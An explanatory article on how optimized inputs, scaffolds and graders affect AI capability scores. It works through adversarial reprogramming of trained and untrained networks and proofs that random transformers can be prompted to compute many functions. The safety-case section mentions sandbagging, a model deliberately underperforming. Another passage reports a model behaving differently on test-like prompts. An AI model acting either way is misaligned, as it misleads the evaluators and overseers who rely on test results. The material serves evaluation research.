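# Inputs optimized to make an arbitrary model look competent, and what they mean for capability evaluation

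## What a capability test measures and where the input comes in

Capability evaluation means testing artificial intelligence (AI) models to find out which tasks they can do and how well. Companies test a model before releasing it, governments and outside institutes test it to judge its risks, and customers compare scores when choosing a product. A score depends on both the model and the input the tester gives it. Testers often try many wordings, sets of worked examples or strings of numbers and keep whichever scores best, which is then an *optimized input*. Such an input may bring out an ability that plain questions missed, or it may supply so much of the solution that a weak model passes. Researchers have even used optimized inputs to get untrained image networks to classify handwritten digits.

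### From question to score

Most of the models discussed here are language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text. A network's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An untrained network's weights are random, and training adjusts them. Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each one into a vector, or list of numbers.

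A *prompt* is the text or other material that the model receives. A *few-shot* prompt puts a handful of solved examples before the real question. Ordinary prompts like these are built from tokens and are called *hard prompts*. A *soft prompt* instead consists of freely chosen vectors that the tester puts before the question. The tester usually finds these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps in whichever direction improves the score, while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors need not match any word, so people can't read a soft prompt the way they read an instruction.

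A *scaffold* is the software around a model that prompts it, runs its tools and processes its outputs. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, built a typical scaffold for its study of post-training enhancements. The program repeatedly lets the model choose between using a tool, for example to run a command on a computer, and taking a step of reasoning.

A *capability* is what a model can reliably do on a class of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The input is one of those conditions.

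A score comes out of a chain with four links. An input builder turns a test item into whatever the model receives, with its instructions, examples or soft prompt. The frozen model (frozen because the tester leaves its weights alone) produces an output. A reader extracts an answer from that output, and a grader compares the answer with the correct one and gives a mark. With *x* for the item, *y* for its correct answer, and B, M, R and G for the builder, model, reader and grader:

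score = average over all items of G( R( M( B(*x*) ) ), *y* )

A search over inputs changes B but not M. The score measures the whole chain, and any link can contribute to it. A scaffold turns the chain into a loop in which the software reads each output, runs the tool the model selected, and builds the next input from the result.

A 2024 experiment shows how much a model's score can depend on the setup around it. Meta had released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in which a model must find and exploit memory bugs in small programs, and had concluded that language models in their present state were not likely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to craft an input that overruns a program's memory. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, noticed that Meta's prompt included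 a whole source file and required a bare answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning. They kept the model but built a new scaffold, Naptime, which gave it room to reason, a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger, and up to twenty separate attempts with an automatic check on each. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests.

Most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason, and the rest came from the extra attempts. With Meta's prompt, the score was 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with twenty. With the new scaffold, it was 0.71 with one attempt.

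Changing only the prompt could matter nearly as much. Meta's prompt did not say that the task called for exploiting a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the twenty-attempt score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The grader also had a flaw. In a second group of tests, it counted any crash as success, and some of the programs contained a built-in check that halted them on an unexpected character, which made them very easy to crash. With that check removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58.

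Retries raise scores without any change in the model or the prompt. Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 12 runs. If one of those runs is drawn at random, the chance of a success is 25%. If five of the 12 are drawn and an automatic checker picks out any that worked, the chance is 84%. Whether 84% is a fair score depends on the use. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that an attacker who is taking apart a program on a private machine can start over as often as needed, but one facing a login page that locks the account after several failures cannot.

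The part of a capability test that people most easily overlook is the reader, the method used to get a result from the model. To find out whether a model can tell a good sentence from a bad one, a tester can ask it directly or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities has given better results for smaller models. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports that asking directly can work better for larger ones, and that it does so by a wide margin for Google's Gemma 4. The paper also suggests that the two methods may test different things, roughly comprehension and production, in which case neither score can be used to correct the other.

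### Two opposite errors

A tester can miss an ability because the input was poor, or credit the model with something that the input supplied. METR concedes in its guidelines for evaluators that its own procedure can lead to both errors. The estimate is too low if evaluators overlook an obstacle that a little more work would have removed, and too high if they dismiss a real failure as a glitch.

Hacking shows why the first error matters. Anyone relying on the score of 0.05 would have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo could not exploit a buffer overflow, when in fact it could, at least in small, tidy test programs. (Glazunov and Brand cautioned that solving isolated puzzles is a long way from doing security research unaided.) The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the error is still easy to make. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that agents solved about 8% of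 its cyber tasks only after it raised their allowance from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

As an example of the second error, suppose a firm wants to buy a model for solving mathematics problems. One vendor reports a score obtained with a long prompt, tuned for weeks, that breaks each problem into steps and fills some of them in. A rival reports its model's score on the bare questions. The first score may well be higher, but the firm's staff will type bare questions and never see that performance. *STaD* (2026) gave models intermediate results for problems they had failed, and scores rose on all three benchmarks. The paper states that this does not reflect improved capability, since the hints were meant to locate the step where each model got stuck. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 12% when uninformative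 filler replaced the supplied values, so the gain came mostly from the content of the hints rather than the extra structure in the prompt.

Even without hints, a change of prompt can reorder a ranking. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined the 7.7% of benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones under a standard prompt, and reports that an instruction to answer briefly put the larger models ahead. That instruction contains nothing about the problem, so the standard prompt had probably hidden an ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues more broadly in *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* that differences in set-up and in how testers access a model make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare, and that for agents the scaffold has a huge effect.

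Some inputs change only how an answer looks. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tested one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and found that exam-like prompts lengthened its visible reasoning by hundreds to thousands of characters but improved accuracy only modestly at best, and inconsistently. A grader that rewarded thoroughness would have recorded an improvement.

### Why evaluators search at all

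If searching invites the second error, evaluators might simply ask plain questions and report what they get. They have two good reasons not to.

Models can have *latent* capabilities, which are present in the weights but absent from ordinary behaviour. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn out such capabilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. Small differences in set-up can hide them. In a 2024 study, METR ran the same version of GPT-4 in its own very simple scaffold and in two ready-made public ones, and the model did noticeably worse in the public ones. More effort does not always produce a clear gain, however. METR's improvements to prompts, tools and the choice of actions raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on its tasks. In hacking challenges,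 Wei and colleagues used eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor to improve an agent's score by more than 40% relative to its starting score. They excluded help from stronger models and outside sources because it would have made it harder to tell what the model itself had contributed.

The other reason is that many safety arguments now depend on negative results. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In the simplest kind, the argument is that the model is unable to do serious harm. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at the time relied mainly on such inability arguments. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes safety cases as resting increasingly on tests of this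 kind.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the argument step by step. A team of mock attackers lists ways someone could use the model to cause a disaster. The team then designs stand-in tasks that a model would have to pass to be able to carry out those plans. The model fails the tasks, even after further training aimed at them. This shows that the model can't carry out the plans only if the further training would have brought out the ability, had the model had it. If an ability is missed, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe. The premise about further training matters most if the model is sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming, because its ordinary answers then understate what it can do.

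Regulators have noticed that test results depend on the input. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says the European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise missed abilities and match what likely misusers could manage. Tests do not always give a negative result. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

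One successful input is enough to show that a model *can* do a task, provided that the input did not do the task itself. Showing that the model *cannot* do it requires a claim about every input that a determined person might find, and nobody can try them all. The best available substitute is a long search that finds no successful input. But the longer and less restricted the search is, the more likely it is to find an input that contains the answers.

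### Held-out items

A standard precaution against the crudest form of this is to retest the best-scoring prompt on fresh questions. Suppose a model has no information about the subject of a ten-question true-or-false quiz, so its answers under any prompt amount to coin flips. Each prompt then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, and a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has a chance of 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, about 62%, of finding at least one that gets it. That prompt would get about five of ten fresh questions right, which would show that its perfect score was luck.

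So testers divide the items before they begin. Four of the ten might be *training* items, which the tester can use freely in the search, for instance as worked examples in the prompt. Three might be *validation* items, on which the tester compares the finished candidates and picks one. The score on those three is a little inflated, because the tester picked the winner for doing well on them. The last three are *held-out* items, which play no part in choosing the input and are used only once, at the end. Three is far too few in practice, since a guesser gets them all right one time in eight. Wei and colleagues divided 90 hacking challenges into 54 for development and 36 for the final test. In its example protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR (2024) has evaluators tune prompts and scaffolds on one set of tasks (it suggests its public ones) and take the score from a separate, unpublished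 set.

Held-out items can expose luck and memorised answers, but they do not show where the skill came from. Suppose the quiz asks whether various long numbers are divisible by eleven, and the winning prompt explains how to check: add and subtract the digits in turn, and see whether the result is zero or a multiple of eleven. That prompt will also do well on fresh numbers, with any model that can follow a recipe and do small sums. This is *elicitation* if the rule was already in the weights and the prompt only brought it into use, and *teaching* if the prompt supplied task structure that the model lacked. The held-out score could be the same either way. A person can read this prompt and see the rule in it, but a soft prompt is a list of numbers and cannot be checked that way. So when a searched-for input raises a score, the score alone does not establish whether the test measured the competence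 of the model or that of the input and the search that produced it.

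## Adversarial reprogramming: making a fixed network do another task

The clearest evidence that an input can supply a skill comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took networks trained to name the objects in photographs and made them count squares and read handwritten digits by placing the same pattern of coloured pixels around every image, without changing any weights. They called this pattern an *adversarial program*.

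The name comes from security research, where an *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that a network mistakes, say, a cat for a computer. Elsayed and colleagues instead wanted to make a network perform a different task. They worried that a spammer might make an online photo service's image classifier solve captchas at the service's expense. The result also matters for capability testing, because the networks scored up to 97.5% on a digit test although nobody had trained them to read digits.

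### How the program works

The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They took in images 299 pixels wide, whereas a handwritten digit in the standard test set, MNIST, is only 28 pixels wide. Elsayed and colleagues put the digit in the middle of an otherwise blank full-size image, X̃, and added the program, P:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X_adv = X̃ + P

W holds one adjustable number for each colour of each pixel. M is a mask, with 0 where the digit sits and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry, so the program forms a frame around the digit without changing it. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, the same range as the pixels. A frame for digits has about 266,000 adjustable numbers.

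The network still outputs one of its 1,000 labels, so a fixed table translates labels into answers to the new task. In the digit task, the first ten labels stand for the ten digits. In the counting task, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. In the four-link chain from the previous section, the frame is part of the input builder and the table is the reader.

To find W, Elsayed and colleagues used gradient descent to minimise

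−log p( h(*y*) | X_adv ) + λ‖W‖²

over a set of training images. Here *y* is the correct answer, h(*y*) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and p is the probability that the network assigns to that label. The first term shrinks as this probability rises. The second penalises large values in W, to limit overfitting, and the constant λ sets how heavily. The search took between 60,000 and 300,000 steps, depending on the task, and adjusted only W. Afterwards the same frame goes around every new image, and the person using it does not need to know the answer.

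This can't work on a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Split the input into the image *x* and the program θ, with weights *v* and *u*:

output = *v*·*x* + *u*·θ

The second term is the same for every image. If the model gives 3 for one image and 1 for another, a program that contributes 5 turns these into 8 and 6. A program can push the model towards always giving the same answer, but it can't change the gap of 2 between these two images.

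Deep networks escape this limit because they contain nonlinear units. A common one is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose a unit receives 3 from one image and 1 from another. If the program contributes −2, the unit outputs 1 and 0. If it contributes −4, the unit outputs 0 both times and responds to neither image. In the first layer the program only adds a constant (a *bias*), but that constant determines which units respond to the image, and so changes how all the later layers process the image.

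### The results of 2018

Elsayed and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, all of older designs. For the counting task, they generated small images with one to ten white squares, and the reprogrammed networks counted correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of 100,000 trials. On held-out MNIST digits, accuracy was 95.0% to 97.5%. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at 58.6% to 69.1%, compared with 10% for guessing.

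The programs can't have worked mainly by reusing the edge and curve detectors that the networks learned from photographs. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by shuffling the pixels of the digits until the images looked like noise. Edge and curve detectors should be of little use on such images, yet accuracy was about 97%, and for four of the six networks it was higher than on the intact digits.

They then repeated the search on the same six architectures with random weights. This mostly failed, although it might have been expected to work if recognizing shapes was unnecessary. Five of the untrained networks reached between 10% and 45% accuracy on MNIST, while the sixth, a 50-layer ResNet, reached 93%.

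Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the task a network originally learned is important for reprogramming. They also mentioned a more mundane possibility, that random weights are badly scaled, unlike trained weights. They left open whether good programs for the random networks did not exist or gradient descent had failed to find them. Later authors were less careful, and in 2021 Zheng and colleagues wrote that reprogramming "usually fails when applied to untrained networks".

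### Untrained networks with working normalization

The more mundane explanation turned out to be largely right. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, traced the problem to *batch normalization* layers, which shift and rescale the signals passing through a network to keep them in a workable range, using a mean and variance recorded during training. In an untrained network, standard software sets these values to 0 and 1, which leaves the signal unchanged, so the network behaves as though it had no normalization layers. In a deep network, this can erase almost all the differences between images. For example, if each of 100 layers shrank those differences by 10%, less than 0.003% of the original difference would remain at the end.

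Englert and Lazić fixed this with one batch of 50 images of random noise. They passed the batch through each untrained network once so that the normalization layers could record the mean and variance of their inputs, then froze everything. The random weights did not change. The noise images contained no digits and had no labels, so this step can't have given the network any information about digits.

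They also tried a second way of combining digit and program. Instead of surrounding the digit with a frame, they enlarged it to full size and blended it with the program, so that the digit contributed about 4.6% of the result and was only faintly visible. With this blend, six untrained networks reached 72.0% to 91.8% on the MNIST test digits. Four of the six designs had also been in the 2018 experiments:

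| Network | Trained, frame (Elsayed and colleagues) | Untrained, frame (Elsayed and colleagues) | Untrained, normalization set, frame (Englert and Lazić) | Untrained, normalization set, blend (Englert and Lazić) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% |

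The fourth column, where the digit is about a tenth as wide as the whole image, is the closest match to the 2018 set-up. Three of the four networks did much better there than in 2018, and the blend then improved all four. So normalization seems to account for a good part of the improvement, but not all of it. The comparison is loose because the two studies also used different software and search settings. Englert and Lazić ran about 24,000 steps, while Elsayed and colleagues had run at least 60,000, so a longer search does not explain the improvement.

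The search was sometimes unreliable. Englert and Lazić ran every setting five times, with new random weights each time. With the blend, scores varied by only one to three percentage points for five of the six networks, but by ten for ResNet-152 V2. With a frame and a large digit, EfficientNet-B0 averaged 51.5% with a standard deviation of 45 points, because some of the five searches found an excellent program and others found nothing. The very low scores of 2018 may also have come from failed searches. A network's score after a failed search is weak evidence that no successful input exists.

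The untrained networks scored lower on harder tasks. At the same blend, they correctly classified 70% to 77% of the images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and 43% to 76% of those in Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

### Silencing the unhelpful neurons

Englert and Lazić also proved that programs for random networks exist, at least for small networks and simple tasks. Their proof shows how to write down a program without searching for one, and a network with four neurons is enough to illustrate the method.

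The network takes four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄. Each neuron applies a ReLU to one of them and multiplies the result by an output weight of +1 or −1. The network's output is the sum of these products. The task is to give a positive output for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and a negative output for (−1, −1, −1, −1). The program is (0, 0, −1.41, +1.41), which is added to each input. The table shows each neuron's contribution.

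| Neuron | Output weight | (1, 1, 1, 1), no program | (−1, −1, −1, −1), no program | (1, 1, 1, 1), with program | (−1, −1, −1, −1), with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(*x*₁) | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| ReLU(−*x*₂) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(*x*₃) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(−*x*₄) | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Output** | | **0** | **0** | **+1** | **−1** |

Without the program, the network outputs 0 for both inputs, so it is useless for the task. The first two neurons push the output in the right direction, but the last two cancel them. The program changes the third neuron's input from 1 to −0.41 in one case and from −1 to −2.41 in the other. Both results are negative, so the neuron outputs 0 each time. The same happens to the fourth neuron, which leaves the first two to determine the network's output.

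The general recipe follows the same steps. Let φ be the pattern of the positive class, *w* a neuron's input weights, and *a* its output weight. The neuron is helpful if *a*(*w*·φ) is positive and unhelpful if it is negative. The program has to contribute 0 to every helpful neuron and −√(*d*/*m*) to every unhelpful one, where *d* is the number of inputs and *m* the number of unhelpful neurons. In the example this is −√(4/2), or −1.41. The program is easy to find in the example because each neuron takes a single input. In a random network every neuron takes a mixture of all the inputs, so finding the program means solving one equation per neuron, with one unknown per input. That is why the proof requires the network to have no more neurons than inputs.

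Real images are noisy, and Englert and Lazić model this by flipping each input number at random with a probability somewhat below one half. In the small example, the output with the program in place is the average of *x*₁ and *x*₂, so a single flip can bring it to 0 and make the program fail. A wide network averages over many helpful neurons, so the flips largely cancel out. Englert and Lazić prove that expected accuracy approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows, provided that the network is wide enough for the amount of noise and the inputs are not so large that they switch the silenced neurons back on.

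The proof covers only two-layer networks and two-class tasks of this kind, while the image networks in the experiments have dozens of layers. Later proofs for transformers, the type of network behind language models, cover a far wider range of tasks. But in this recipe, the knowledge of the task comes from the program. Nobody can write the program without φ, the pattern that the network is supposed to recognise, whereas the random weights were set before anyone chose a task. With the program (−1.41, +1.41, 0, 0), which silences the first two neurons instead, the same network gives −1 for the first input and +1 for the second, the reverse of the original task.

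### When training gets in the way

A random network is flexible because its neurons' weight vectors point in many directions. Training can remove that variety, and Englert and Lazić proved that reprogramming can then fail.

Suppose that a two-layer network learns to give +1 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 for (−1, −1, −1, −1), and that training continues indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every neuron either becomes negligible relative to the others or ends up pointing along one of two directions, one for each class. The network then reduces to ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(−*s*), where *s* is the average of the four inputs. This equals *s*, so the network has become linear. A program can only add some constant *c*, which makes the two outputs 1 + *c* and −1 + *c*. No value of *c* makes the first negative and the second positive, so no program can reverse the classification. The random four-neuron network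 could do the task with either assignment of labels.

The theorem covers training sets in which examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of opposite classes do not. Write α for the angle between φ, the pattern of the new task, and the direction along which the trained network separates its two original classes. If the new task points the wrong way, so that α is more than 90 degrees, then no program can achieve an accuracy above

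½ + ½ exp(−2*d*τ² cos²α)

where τ measures how far the flipping probability lies below one half. With 10,000 inputs, τ = 0.1 and cos α = −0.2, the limit is about 50.02%, which is no better than guessing. Swapping the two output labels would rescue a task like this. But someone who has to fix the labels before seeing the task will fail on half of the possible directions either way.

It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. The theorem assumes endless training in infinitely small steps, and Englert and Lazić left it to future experiments to check whether long training has the same effect. The ImageNet classifiers of 2018 were fully trained and still easy to reprogram.

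### Where the knowledge of digits came from

An untrained network can read nine digits out of ten because the program contains information taken from labelled digits. Englert and Lazić ran their search on 60,000 correctly labelled digits and went through the whole set 20 times. For most of the networks, the program had 150,528 adjustable numbers, more than two for every training digit. The network's weights were random, its normalization values came from noise, and the table matching labels to digits was arbitrary. Everything in the system that was specific to handwritten digits therefore came from the labelled examples, and the search could store it only in the program.

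The program is a fixed picture and computes nothing by itself. The network contributed many random nonlinear functions of the image, and the search found a constant input that made their combined output track the digit. These functions were no more suited to digits than to clothes or Japanese characters, so this counts as teaching in the terms of the previous section. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies a closely related case, in which the weights stay random and training adjusts only the biases.

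The score of about 90% comes from 10,000 held-out digits. A tester who saw only that score would have had good reason, by the usual standards, to conclude that the network could read digits.

The same doubt extends to the trained networks. Inception V3 scored 97.5% with ImageNet weights and 90.2% with random ones. Taken at face value, these scores mean that training added about seven points and the network could reach the other ninety without it. This is a reason to run the same search on an untrained network as a control.

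### Reprogramming since 2025

Researchers now mostly use the method, under the name *model reprogramming*, to adapt large trained models with few resources. *REFINE* (2025), which uses it to defend models against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in them), lists applications from biomedical data to predicting amputees' joint movements. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) still gives the 2018 formula, for models that users can reach only through an online service, where the search often has to work without gradients. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) puts adversarial programs in one framework with soft prompts and written instructions. It traces them to the same cause as adversarial examples, which is that well-chosen changes to the input can drastically change a network's output.

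Some of the performance once credited to input programs probably comes from the reader, which converts the network's outputs into answers for the new task. The 2018 table used only ten of a network's 1,000 outputs. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) left the program at its starting values and used all 1,000. They passed the training images through the frozen network once and recorded the average output for each class and how the outputs varied together. From these they calculated a weighted sum of the outputs for each class. On twelve image tasks with a ResNet-18, this method averaged 69.1% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for a method that trained a program and a linear readout together over 200 passes through the data.

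On CIFAR-10, the new readout reached 86.9%, compared with a best score of 69.1% in 2018, but Li and colleagues also enlarged the pictures to full size, which may account for part of the difference. Training the program still helped when the images were unlike the photographs the network had learned from. Twenty passes of program training raised accuracy from 60.6% to 84.7% on house numbers in street scenes, and from 75.9% to 84.5% on traffic signs. These scores still don't measure the network alone, because information about the task also enters through the readout. For a ten-class task, the readout has about 10,000 numbers of its own, all calculated from labelled examples.

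Recent theory has returned to the question of how much the original training matters. Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, consider earlier proofs, including that of Englert and Lazić, too restricted to explain the method in general. They treat the reprogrammed model as an extremely wide network, for which the mathematics becomes simpler. Its behaviour then depends on a matrix that records, for each pair of training images, how far an adjustment that changes the output for one also changes it for the other. If two images are almost indistinguishable in this sense, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, λ_min, is close to zero, and there is no guarantee that the model can learn to give them different answers. The upper limit on the training error is proportional to

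1 − λ_min / (σ + λ_min)

where σ is a constant that controls overfitting. When λ_min is nine times σ, this factor is 0.1. Under further assumptions, Chung and colleagues connect the eigenvalue to that of the original model, which would explain why better models are usually easier to reprogram. The limit itself does not depend on how the eigenvalue came to be large, however, so it is compatible with the success of well-scaled random networks.

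Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, ask instead how many labelled examples the search needs. For programs that are added to the input, their answer is roughly

(*c*·*p* + *h* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where *p* is the number of adjustable values in the program, *c* depends on the network, and *h* measures how freely the output table can vary. With that many examples, the result is within ε of the best that any program and table could achieve, except with probability δ. The number is a worst-case guarantee. The programs of 2022 had more adjustable values than there were training digits, so the formula guarantees nothing about them, and they worked on new digits all the same.

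Ye and colleagues also tested a very small search on two networks trained on upright digits. The new task was to classify a digit lying on its side as odd or even. The search could rotate the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and label each of the network's ten possible answers odd or even, which makes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 combinations. With 50 labelled examples, it found the rotation that sets the digits upright, and the error on new digits was below 1% for both networks. Without the rotations, the error stayed at 35% or more even with 3,200 examples. On untrained networks, the full search with 3,200 examples left errors of 44% and 51%, close to guessing.

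Ye and colleagues conclude from this that the added input and output steps help only when the network already separates the relevant classes. This is convincing for a search this small, because a choice among 4,096 combinations of a rotation and a table can't convey what a seven looks like. The trained networks must already have contained this information, and the search only elicited it. The conclusion does not extend to a program with 150,528 adjustable numbers trained on 60,000 labelled digits, which was enough to make a network with random weights read digits.

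## Proofs that untrained transformers can be prompted to do almost any task

Englert and Lazić's proof covered two-layer networks and two-class tasks. Researchers have since proved far more general results for transformers. Some show that one carefully built transformer can do any task in a broad class if it gets the right prompt, and others show much the same for untrained transformers with random weights. The theorems differ in what counts as "any task" and in how much the prompt contributes.

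A transformer works on a row of vectors, one for each token. Its main component, *attention*, takes each vector and scores it against every vector in the row, including itself. An operation called *softmax* turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the attention layer uses these weights to average transformed copies of the vectors. A soft prompt adds vectors to the row, which changes the average.

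### One special transformer or almost all of them

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that a single transformer can approximate every sequence-to-sequence function whose output changes at no more than a chosen rate as the input changes (a *Lipschitz* condition), given a suitable soft prompt for each function. Such a transformer exists for any choice of rate and permitted average error.

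The proof shows how to build the transformer. Wang and colleagues round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and give each function a number. If the input and output are each a single value with four possible levels, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions. With ten levels there are ten billion. The transformer's weights contain all of these functions, and the prompt only supplies the number of the one to use. In the random image networks, by contrast, everything specific to the task was in the input.

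Two results from 2024 show that a fixed transformer can compute a wide range of functions when only its prompt or prefix changes. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. The user adjusts a *prefix*, a set of vectors that goes directly into the attention layer. A review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), points out that this proof came without experiments and does not imply that anyone could find such a prefix in practice. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that one transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, each with its own prompt. The transformer writes out intermediate steps, and they report that it needs on the order of *t* log *t* of them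 for a computation that takes *t* steps on an ordinary computer.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, object that earlier results of this kind depend on particular weights, which training may never produce or even come close to. They prove that a network with randomly drawn weights has, with probability 1, a good prompt for every function in the class. Some networks lack such prompts, such as one with all its weights at zero, but the probability of drawing one at random is zero. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, also cover untrained networks, but they check individual networks by experiment.

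| Result | Networks covered | Tasks covered | What the user adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One transformer, built for the chosen class and error | Sequence-to-sequence functions that change at a limited rate | Soft prompt |
| Petrov, Torr and Bibi | One attention head with particular weights | Continuous functions | Prefix |
| Qiu and colleagues | One transformer, built for the purpose | All computable functions | Prompt made of tokens |
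| Hsu and Lai | Almost every one-layer attention network with random weights | Functions from one point to one number, with limits on how abruptly they change | Soft prompt |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Llama 4, and the untrained networks they tested | All computations, if the text can grow without limit | System prompt, or the vectors that stand for symbols |

### How a random attention layer can compute a square

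Hsu and Lai's network is about as simple as a transformer can be. It turns a query point *x* into a vector, passes it through one attention layer with a single head, and maps the result to a single number. It has no other layers. In the most general version of the theorem, all the weights in these three steps are random.

The proof makes this network imitate a statistical method from 1964, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. The method starts from *n* known points *x*ᵢ with values *y*ᵢ, and estimates the value at a new point *x* by averaging the known values, with more weight on nearby points:

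estimate(*x*) = Σ *k*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *k*ᵢ, where *k*ᵢ = exp( −‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*² )

The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the function squares its input, the known points are 0, 1 and 2, the bandwidth is 0.5 and the query is 1.

| Known point | Value | Distance from query | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
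| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.541 |
| **Sum** | | | **1.271** | **1.541** |

The estimate is 1.541 / 1.271, or about 1.21. The true answer is 1. The estimate is too high because the 4 on one side pulls it up more than the 0 on the other pulls it down. The error shrinks with more known points and a smaller bandwidth.

Attention also computes a weighted average in which each weight is the exponential of a score. The network will therefore reproduce the estimator if each known point gets one prompt vector, and if the scores and values of these vectors come out right. Multiplying out the exponent shows which scores are needed:

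−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*² = −‖*x*‖² / 2*h*² + *x*·*x*ᵢ / *h*² − ‖*x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*²

The first term on the right is the same for every known point, so it cancels when the estimator divides one sum by the other. What remains is a multiple of *x* plus a constant. The attention score between the query and a fixed prompt vector *p* has the same form, *x*·(*Ap*) + *b*·*p*, where *A* and *b* come from the network's weights. The prompt vector for point *i* then has to satisfy three conditions:

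*Ap*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ / *h*²

*b*·*p*ᵢ = −‖*x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*² + β

*v*·*p*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ

The vector *v* also comes from the weights and determines the value the network extracts from a prompt vector. The constant β is explained below. These equations are linear in the entries of *p*ᵢ. If the query has *d* coordinates, there are *d* + 2 equations, and the number of unknowns equals the network's width. The equations have a solution whenever the rows of *A*, *b* and *v* are linearly independent, and Hsu and Lai prove that random weights meet this condition with probability 1.

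A network of width 3 is enough for the square function. Let *A* = (1, 1, 0), *b* = (0, 1, 1) and *v* = (1, 1, 1), with small whole numbers standing in for random ones, and let β be 10. The equations then give these prompt vectors:

| Known point | Required *A*·*p* | Required *b*·*p* | Required *v*·*p* | Prompt vector *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | (−10, 10, 0) |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | (−7, 11, −3) |
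| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | (2, 6, −4) |

For the query 1, the scores are 10, 12 and 10. Their exponentials are in the ratio 0.135 : 1 : 0.135, as in the estimator.

The constant β is there because the query's own vector is also in the row, so the network includes it in the average. In this example, the query has a score of 3 and a value of 2. With β at 0, the prompt vectors would score 0, 2 and 0, and the network would return 1.75. Raising all three scores by 10 cuts the query's share of the average to about 0.01%, and the network returns 1.21.

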